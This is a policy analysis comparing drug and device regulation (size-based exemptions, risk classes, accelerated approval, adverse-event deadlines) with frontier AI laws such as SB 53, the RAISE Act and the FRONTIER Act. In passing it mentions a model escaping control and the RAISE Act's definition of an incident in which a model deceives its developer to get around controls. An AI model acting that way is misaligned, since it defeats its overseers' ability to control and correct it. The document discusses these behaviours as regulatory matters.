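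Most of the suspended duties concern how pharmacies exchange, store and retrieve tracing data, but the FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024) also suspends a direct check on the product. A pharmacy with a suspect medicine would normally have to verify the identifiers on a set proportion of the packages. A small pharmacy doesn't have to do this while the exemption lasts. It must still meet the act's other verification duties, but a check of the lot number alone could miss counterfeits if someone copied a genuine lot number onto many boxes.

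The exemption also benefits larger companies. A wholesaler that sells to a small pharmacy can leave package-level identifiers out of the data for those sales, so the gap in the tracing record begins with the wholesaler.

This exemption reduces a safety duty based on the size of a firm. The FDA justifies it by saying that it maintains public health and helps patients keep access to certain prescription drugs. If the cost of new software forced a rural pharmacy to close, its customers might be worse off than with weaker tracing. The FDA's letter doesn't estimate either risk.

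Small pharmacies still have substantial duties. They may trade only with authorised partners, must investigate suspect products and must keep or have access to transaction data, as the National Community Pharmacists Association reminds its members in *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026). ArentFox Schiff describes an FDA warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which had handled products without the required identifier and could not show that it had dealt only with authorised partners.

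The temporary exemption could also lead to a permanent one for some pharmacies. The act requires the FDA to assess whether small pharmacies can obtain, afford and use the necessary technology. More than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers answered the FDA's survey, according to NCPA. The FDA must consider the results when it provides alternative ways to comply, including different deadlines and a process for waiving requirements that cause undue economic hardship.

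Pharmacies don't have to tell the FDA that they are using the exemption or prove that they qualify. A pharmacy can stop verifying identifiers based on its own staff count, while a device maker must submit its tax returns to save about $21,500 on a 510(k) notice.

The EU, by contrast, gave large and small companies the same extension for devices in the same risk class. When device makers and notified bodies could not meet the timetable of the 2017 device regulation, the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class and some other conditions.

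### The outside compliance expert in EU device law

Article 15 of the EU device regulation requires a manufacturer to employ at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. Micro and small enterprises may use an outside expert instead. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

The expert's qualifications and tasks are the same in both cases. MDCG's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), from a group of national regulators, says that the expert normally needs either a relevant degree and a year of experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years of such experience. The expert must make sure that the company checks devices before their release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors devices on sale, and reports serious incidents.

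A small company that relies on an outside expert must also have that expert "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, though not necessarily 24 hours a day. It has to document the arrangement, for example in a contract that guarantees the expert's availability. According to BSI's *Does your person responsible for regulatory compliance meet the required criteria?*, a small manufacturer outside the EU can't use an expert from the same external organisation as the expert of its EU representative. This prevents a consultancy from checking its own work.

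On paper, then, the exception lets an outside expert fill the role but does not lower the standard. In practice, a consultant with many clients may see only the documents each one sends, and miss problems that an employee would see on the factory floor. But an outside expert may also do the job better, because a company with ten employees might otherwise give it to somebody who has little time for it. The text of Article 15 does not show which outcome is more common.

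The European Commission proposed relaxing the rule in December 2025, but the proposal is not yet law. A small company's outside expert would only have to be "available", according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*. This would reduce the duty itself, though modestly, since the rule's force comes mostly from the expert's qualifications and tasks. The proposal would also cut the fees that notified bodies charge, by 50% for micro enterprises and 25% for small ones, according to Casus Consulting.

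A concession for small device makers covers much of the industry. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that small and medium-sized companies make up around 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies, and that most of these have fewer than 50 employees. By headcount alone, at least 45% of the industry could be small enough to use an outside expert. If the EU exempted companies of that size from clinical evidence requirements, it would lose its check on a large share of manufacturers. The Commission instead proposes to simplify many rules for companies of every size, partly because it fears that heavy requirements lead manufacturers, especially smaller ones, to withdraw devices that patients need.

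Article 15 sets a lower requirement for makers of custom-made devices, who can appoint somebody with two years of experience in a relevant field of manufacturing and no degree. This exception depends on the product, so large manufacturers of custom-made devices can use it too.

### Exemptions that depend on patients or units

US law contains larger departures from the normal evidence requirements, and their limits count patients or devices.

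| Exemption | Limit | What it relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian device | A condition that affects no more than 8,000 people in the US a year | Proof of effectiveness |
| Custom device | No more than five units a year of one type | Premarket approval |
| Orphan drug | A disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the US | Fees, taxes and competition, but not the legal standard of evidence |

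The humanitarian device exemption is the most relevant of these to the claim that medicine rarely relaxes safety rules. A company normally has to give reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective. For a humanitarian device, it doesn't have to prove effectiveness, because so few patients are available for a trial. It must still show that the device won't expose patients to an unreasonable risk and that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

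These devices are also allowed only if no comparable device is available through the normal routes. A review board or similar local committee must approve their use at each hospital, except in emergencies. The manufacturer generally can't make a profit, with some exceptions, notably for children's devices. Congress raised the patient limit from 4,000 to 8,000 in 2016.

The custom device exemption is narrower, but it removes the need for FDA approval entirely. A doctor or dentist must order the device, usually for a patient with an unusual anatomy or condition that no device sold in the country can treat. The manufacturer must still follow the FDA's manufacturing rules, report adverse events and tell the FDA each year about the custom devices it has supplied. The exemption covers at most five units of a device type a year, which directly limits how many people a defect can hurt. A revenue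 limit would not do this, because a company with low revenue can still sell thousands of units.

Orphan drugs receive mostly financial help. The developer gets a tax credit for part of the cost of its trials, and for seven years after approval the FDA generally won't approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease. The developer also pays no application fee unless the application includes a use for a disease that isn't rare, as the FDA's *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2022* (2023) explains. A drug for a more common disease can also qualify if its developer can't reasonably expect US sales to recover the cost.

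The developer of an orphan drug still has to show that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA may accept smaller or fewer trials when patients are scarce, so the evidence can be weaker in practice even though the legal standard is the same. Companies also have an incentive to define a disease narrowly enough to fit under the limit on patient numbers.

### How far the legal texts support the claim

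These texts largely support the claim that medical law seldom lowers safety requirements for a company because it is small. None of the concessions described here lets a small company sell a new drug or a high-risk device on weaker evidence because of its size. The other half of the claim, that medicine subsidises small firms, is true only in a limited sense. The size-based subsidies reduce fees, but the company must still pay for the evidence, which costs far more. The tax credit for orphan-drug trials helps with that cost, but eligibility depends on the disease rather than the size of the company.

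Small pharmacies are the strongest counterexample because they show that a regulator will suspend a safety check for small firms when it believes that they can't afford to comply and that patients would suffer if they closed. The FDA has extended the suspension once, so supporters of a lighter tier for AI developers can fairly cite it as a precedent.

The pharmacy example is a weaker precedent for the developer of a frontier model. A pharmacy sells drugs that other companies designed, tested and had to prove safe and effective, regardless of who would sell them. When a small laboratory trains a frontier model from scratch, no other company has already tested it. A pharmacy is more like a startup that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model, and American frontier laws already generally exclude such startups.

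Humanitarian devices are the best example of medicine not always demanding the same evidence, but they support a threshold based on the number of patients rather than firm size. Compounding, in which pharmacies prepare medicines themselves, also departs from normal approval, under conditions on how and for whom a pharmacy prepares them.

The legal texts also can't show whether small firms meet the standard in practice. Inspectors might visit them less often, or reviewers might be more patient with their incomplete applications. Strict rules could drive some small firms out of business or lead them to sell their products to larger rivals before approval. The remaining firms would all have met the same standard, but the law would be much harsher on small firms than its text suggests.

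### Fee waivers and advice for AI developers

Copying the FDA's fee waiver would do little for small AI developers, because the fees in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to large ones. The bigger expenses are the tests, the safety framework and the audit. An AI equivalent would therefore require every frontier developer to assess its models, and use public money to pay part of the cost for those with little revenue. A government institute could also run some of the tests for free.

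Of the invented developers described earlier, B has $60 million in annual revenue and C has $10 million. Under the FDA's device thresholds, B would pay a quarter of the standard fee for its first premarket approval application and C would pay nothing. Both would still have to submit the required evidence, whereas SB 53 requires neither to write a safety framework. A subsidy based on the FDA's thresholds would give money even to B, which has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and hardly needs it. A legislature could avoid this by counting spending as well as revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does.

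An advice office could help a developer work out whether its training run will cross a compute threshold, explain which incidents the developer must report, and comment on its draft framework before publication. It could also publish standard tests so that small companies don't each have to design their own. Under a rule modelled on Article 15, a small laboratory could hire an outside safety expert with the same qualifications and duties as the expert a large laboratory employs, provided the outside expert had full access to the model and its test results.

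Giving small developers extra time would be riskier than giving them money or advice. A developer could release a model during the extension, and if the weights were public, nobody could recall them after the deadline. A legislature could limit the extension to paperwork, such as registration and annual summaries, and still require safety tests before release.

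## Risk classes and staged approval for drugs and devices

The evidence a drug or device company must give regulators depends mostly on how dangerous its product could be and how far testing has progressed, not on the company's size.

### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts more than 1,700 generic types of device into three classes (Sarata, 2023, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*). An elastic bandage is in class I, a stethoscope in class II and a silicone breast implant in class III. Makers in every class generally have to follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, listing their products, following manufacturing rules and labelling the products correctly. In class II the FDA can add special controls for a particular type of device, such as extra warnings or studies after it goes on sale. Class III is for devices that keep people alive, stay inside the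 body or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out the main routes to market.

| Route | Devices | What the maker must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Many class I types and some class II types | Nothing, but general controls still apply |
| 510(k) clearance | Some class I types and most class II types | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
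| De Novo classification | New types of low or moderate risk | General controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

For a 510(k), the maker compares its device with the older one on intended use, technology and, where necessary, performance in tests. Only some of these notices need clinical evidence. The route spares companies from repeating trials for every new version of a familiar product, but a clearance is only as reliable as the evidence behind the older device. The route would also suit frontier AI badly, because developers usually build a new model to do things its predecessor couldn't, and safety reviewers most need to examine those new abilities.

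A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III automatically, even if it is nearly harmless. De Novo classification lets its maker ask for a lower class. If the maker proposes class II, it must also draft the special controls and explain why they would be enough. Once the FDA agrees, the device can go on sale, and competitors can use it as the comparison for their own 510(k) notices. The first company therefore pays for evidence that later ones can rely on. The automatic class III assignment resembles the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can also contest.

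The FDA can also move a whole type of device up or down a class in response to new information. It must first publish a proposed order, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. Economists have studied moves to a lower class to measure the effects of lighter rules. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could only raise thresholds, which would be like moving devices to a lower class.

### How a drug reaches more people

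American drug approval grew out of a poisoning in 1937. The company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. In 1962 it extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

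A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. The company must wait 30 days before starting the trial, and the FDA can block it during that time. An ethics committee must also approve the plan.

The FDA's public guide to drug development gives typical numbers for the phases that follow.

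| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs of benefit and for side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Establish the benefit and find less common side effects | 25 to 30% |

At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The company then seeks approval for a stated use.

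Larger trials can rule out rarer harms. If nobody in a trial of *n* people suffers a particular injury, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 100 people that is 3%, and for 3,000 people it is 0.1%. A drug that caused no such injuries in a trial of 3,000 could still cause them in 1,000 of the first million people who took it, so companies keep reporting adverse events after approval.

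The phases also help small companies without lowering the standard. A startup can pay for a trial of 50 people and use the results to raise money for the next one. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) notes that many developers of drugs for rare diseases depend on payments tied to progress in their trials. Staging helps an AI developer less, because it has to pay for the training run before anyone can test the finished model.

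### Accelerated approval and its record

Some patients will die before a phase 3 trial ends, so since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions on the basis of a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the pathway with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia.

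Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined how often later trials confirmed a clinical benefit. Counting each use of a drug separately, they found 129 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2023, of which 46 had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, at least nine of them without that evidence. Another 10 had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

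Among all 48 conversions in the study, including more recent ones, 19 were based on longer survival, 21 were based on progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse), and one followed a negative trial. Conversion makes it harder for the FDA to require the company to finish further trials or to withdraw the drug, as Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research in its *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

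The other 57% of these drugs may still have helped patients. Some trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsened, which can hide a gain in survival, and other trials hadn't finished. But patients were taking drugs whose benefit nobody had established, often years after approval.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) measured results by patient instead of by drug. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, got early access to a cancer drug through the pathway between 2012 and 2020. About 45% of them took it for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% for a use that later lost its approval. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

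*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It found better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs it studied in solid tumours. Some of the researchers work for Genentech, a maker of cancer drugs, and real-world comparisons can mislead if the patients who receive a new drug differ from those who don't.

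### Overdue trials and the 2022 reform

Once a company can sell a drug under early approval, it has little to gain from finishing the confirmatory trial quickly, because a bad result could end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join the trial, where they might not receive the drug, once their doctor can prescribe it.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), measured the delays. Of 278 applications approved through the pathway by the end of 2021, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and almost twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with late trials.

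A long wait between accelerated and full approval can be a warning sign about a drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted from accelerated to full. Conversion took longer for drugs with low benefit or safety concerns at the time of accelerated approval, and was faster for drugs that showed high benefit in confirmatory trials.

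Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, shows how weak the initial evidence can be. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought a drug would have to restore at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. Exondys 51 restored less than 1%, but the FDA approved it in 2016. Its maker, Sarepta, did not produce the confirmatory data in the time allowed and still sells the drug.

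Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants the approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. According to RAPS, the FDA generally counts a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, enrolment has begun, and the company's plans and progress suggest it will finish on time.

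The early results are encouraging but limited. The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, under the old procedure when its maker objected. It took seven months to remove Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug, under the new procedure. Withdrawals of cancer approvals rose from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then, but the increase began before the law passed.

*The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, still found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. The inspector general's earlier count of 35 was of applications, not individual requirements, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure the effect of the reform.

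The reform is harder on companies with little money. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 patients in the United States. The company planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only if the drug was approved. A rule that the trial must start before approval conflicts with that plan. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let enrolment in the trial begin in early 2026. The law makes no exception for small firms, but the FDA can waive the requirement case by case, and a company's finances may affect how much it needs a waiver.

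### Proposals for staged approval of AI models

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether this system could work for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They think simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly, though better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the problems.

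The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, which is one argument for requiring approval. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but it can't earn anything from a drug that the FDA won't let it sell. The institute finds that the FDA's record is weaker after a product goes on sale, which fits the history of overdue trials.

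Another argument is that approval produces knowledge. Drug companies learned much of what they know about how their products work because they needed evidence to sell them. The institute would also require AI developers to show that their systems bring benefits, since nobody can judge whether the risks are worth taking without such evidence.

*Certified Safe* contains the more detailed plan, although it borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before starting any training run above some large compute threshold. The developer would describe the model, forecast how its capabilities would develop and agree on security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose a test for each one. After training, the developer would run the tests and the regulator would check the results. If the model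 passed, the developer would receive a document stating the conditions of release and the precautions that must continue.

The plan uses compute to decide which models need approval and doesn't consider revenue. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the hypothetical developer C, with $10 million in annual revenue, would go through the same steps as A, with $20 billion. One of the five main challenges *Certified Safe* lists is that compute may be an inadequate measure.

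The closest current American equivalent to staged approval for AI is a June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A drug company also waits 30 days before its first human trial, but the FDA can forbid the trial during that period.

In practice the government has gone further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. This system lacks the published standard of evidence that makes drug approval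 predictable for companies.

### Objections and replies

A drug has a stated use, and a trial can measure whether patients who take it live longer. A general model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so it has no single use to approve and no obvious endpoint for a trial to measure. The AI Now Institute doubts that a regulator could identify all the possible harms of such a model in advance.

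The regulator could instead require tests for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something like this to the US Senate in 2023, with a licensing agency and specific tests that a model must pass before release. This is a good answer for the dangers on the list, but a pass would give no information about a danger that nobody had thought to include, and a test can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

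The AI Now Institute proposes applying FDA-style review to finished applications, where the use is clear. A tool that reads X-rays, for example, can be tested on X-rays. The institute suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for the general models on which these applications are built, as Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue. Reviewing applications alone would miss the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address, because a person seeking help with a weapon can go straight to the general model.

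Timing is also a problem, because a drug still in the laboratory endangers very few people, while a model can cause harm before release if somebody steals it, its developer uses it carelessly inside the company, or it escapes control. *Certified Safe* addresses this by requiring permission before training. Drug law also has an early gate, since the FDA can block the first human trial, but at that stage the FDA has results from tests of the drug itself. An AI regulator would have only forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet. Permission to train could therefore secure good protection against theft, but it couldn't establish that the model was safe. *Certified Safe* also notes that a developer might secretly use an unapproved model internally.

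Staged release of AI may also limit harm less than a clinical trial does. If a phase 1 drug is poisonous, it can hurt at most the 100 or so people who take it. If a developer gives a model to 100 testers, one of them could use it to attack thousands of people who never agreed to take part. Carpenter and Ezell give risks that spread from one party to others as one reason to doubt that drug-style approval would suit AI. A developer can reduce the danger by choosing testers carefully, keeping the model on its own computers and monitoring its use. If nobody else has a copy, the developer can also cut off access within minutes, faster than any drug recall.

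Critics Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, also warn that an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to technological stagnation. The institute itself accepts that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition between drug companies. Requiring a licence for AI would probably reduce competition between AI companies too, unless governments paid for some of the tests.

### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices

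The FDA already regulates AI according to its medical use. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in class II and through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Few if any generate text or images. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that none appeared to, but *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, cites a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. That product uses a language model for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision.

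On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither a rule nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales: the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause, and how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels of independence. At the lowest, the software gives information without pointing to an action, such as a patient's risk of future heart disease. At the second, it directs the user, for example by strongly recommending emergency care. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the highest, it acts alone.

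Both scales matter, so two fully autonomous products can differ in risk. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A company could build both on the same language model. A compute threshold gives that model one status regardless of how people use it, while the FDA's approach would require evidence suited to each product's risk.

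Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't explained how positions on the two scales correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much testing each position would need.

The FDA's proposed tests partly answer the objection that general models have no endpoint. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency accepts a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing. The FDA therefore draws on how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without encountering every illness they might treat. A device would first take standard tests of medical knowledge, safety and reliability, including attempts to push it outside its intended role. It would then face more realistic checks, which could range from tests on old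 patient records, through "shadow" use in which doctors don't see its answers, to a full clinical study for some products.

This works partly because medicine has a standard for comparison. The FDA suggests measuring a device against a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical practising clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. No comparable profession can set the acceptable score on a test of whether a model might help cause a catastrophe.

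The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. That leaves a small device maker responsible for a component it didn't build and can't fully inspect, and that its supplier may change. The agency asks whether model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it for device makers to cite in their applications. It acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to do so.

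Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics, which advises device makers, welcomes the idea because studies before sale can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the FDA has offered device makers this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

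Accelerated approval shows why the FDA might hesitate, since it also grants early permission in exchange for later evidence. Monitoring software should be easier than finishing a drug trial, because the data come from ordinary use and the company doesn't have to recruit patients who could get the product anyway. But the company would still have a reason to delay or play down bad results once sales had begun. The 2022 drug reform suggests a safeguard that would work for both medical software and frontier models. The regulator could require the monitoring to be running before it allows the release.

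## Reporting duties that vary with the severity of harm

When a drug or device injures somebody, a small company has to report it as quickly as a large one. The deadline depends on how serious the harm is, how urgently somebody must act, or whether the problem is new. AI laws also give large and small developers the same deadlines, but under some of these laws a developer's size determines whether it can be fined and whether it must have a system for finding incidents.

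### Medical deadlines

An American device manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The same deadline covers a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

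The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) shortens the deadline to five working days when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. A death alone doesn't trigger the shorter deadline. A manufacturer might have 30 days to report a death that followed a user's mistake, but only five working days to report a fault in a batch of pacemakers that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

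Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. They have the same deadline for serious injuries, but normally report these only to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty, and this exemption isn't limited to small organisations, since it also covers large group practices. The regulations also exempt dental and optical laboratories of any size.

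For drugs, reporting duties depend on whether a reaction is unexpected as well as how severe it is. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives a company 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, hospitalization, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the label lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.

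Other reactions go into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. The company can hold even a fatal reaction for the next periodic report if the label already lists it. Once reports are yearly, the company has 60 days after each anniversary of approval to file, so the FDA might not learn of a death early in the period for 14 months.

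The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) gives device makers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious public health threat. These are maximums, and the maker must report immediately once it establishes that its device could reasonably have caused the incident. A maker must report an incident even if it isn't sure the incident is reportable, and it can send an incomplete report first.

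In December 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 15-day limit to 30 days for incidents that don't involve a death, a serious decline in health or a public health threat.

### AI deadlines

The table compares these rules with the main AI ones. None of the deadlines varies with the size of the firm.

| Rule | Deadlines | What sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US devices | 30 days; 5 working days for urgent hazards | Urgency |
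| US drugs | 15 days if serious and unexpected; otherwise quarterly, later yearly | Severity and novelty |
| EU devices | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Severity |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Urgency |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Urgency |
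| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Urgency |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Urgency |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Type and severity of harm |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Type and severity of harm |

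Of the two EU rules, Article 73 covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, and the code covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of those models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code specifies how many days that phrase allows. It also asks signatories to update the regulator at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

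California's 15-day reporting deadline was a concession. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists a 72-hour window among the stricter requirements of the vetoed SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. New York and Illinois returned to 72 hours (Levi and colleagues confirm this for the Illinois act), so a developer covered by all three laws will have to meet the shorter deadline.

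The laws also start the reporting period at different moments. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack, a legal database. In New York, it starts no later than when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*. A developer in New York therefore can't gain time by prolonging its investigation, but a developer in California could argue that it hadn't yet discovered the incident.

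### What developer size decides

Under the American AI laws, training compute determines who must report critical safety incidents, and all frontier developers are covered. Of the hypothetical developers described earlier, A has $20 billion in annual revenue and C has $10 million, but New York would require both to report similar incidents within 72 hours of learning of them.

Size does affect enforcement. C would break the law by not reporting, but in New York and California it couldn't face the main civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

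Size also affects whether a developer has to look for incidents. A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but a developer in the basic tier needs no framework. C could therefore comply with New York's reporting rule for years simply because it had no way of noticing an incident. By contrast, the Code of Federal Regulations requires every device manufacturer to have written procedures for finding and evaluating reportable events and to let FDA staff inspect its files. Drug companies of every size must also have written procedures.

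### Dangerous events without injuries

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the fourth requires no actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

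California's definition has the same condition about injuries, and so does the May version of the Illinois bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Under these definitions, if a criminal group stole a model that could help design a weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour deadline wouldn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

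US device law is stricter here, since a manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if it has injured no one. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach because, under the U.S. House text, theft of weights and loss of control count whether or not they cause an injury.

### The resemblance between the EU's AI and device deadlines

The EU's lawmakers very probably took Article 73's deadlines from the device regulation. Both laws set deadlines of 15, 10 and two days, require companies to take account of the incident's severity, and allow an incomplete first report. Their sentences about deaths are almost identical, except that Article 73 uses "provider" and "high-risk AI system" where the device regulation uses "manufacturer" and "device".

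The drafting history is less conclusive. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained only the 15-day limit, and in 2023 the European Parliament asked for 72 hours. The two- and 10-day limits appear in the final act of 2024. Its recital on incident reporting describes the kinds of harm covered but doesn't explain where the deadlines came from, so the evidence that they were copied is their wording.

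Lawmakers left two of the device regulation's reporting rules out of Article 73. One requires a company to report an incident even if it is unsure whether it has to. The other lets companies combine common, well-documented incidents into periodic summaries if the authorities agree to the format, content and frequency.

### The FDA's alternative summary reports

The FDA has tried summary reporting on a much larger scale. Its regulations let it exempt a company from individual device reports, or accept quarterly or annual reports instead. In 1997 it used this kind of power to start the alternative summary reporting programme, which let makers of certain devices send quarterly lists of well-known malfunctions and injuries. This saved work for both the companies and the FDA's reviewers. The programme was not supposed to cover deaths.

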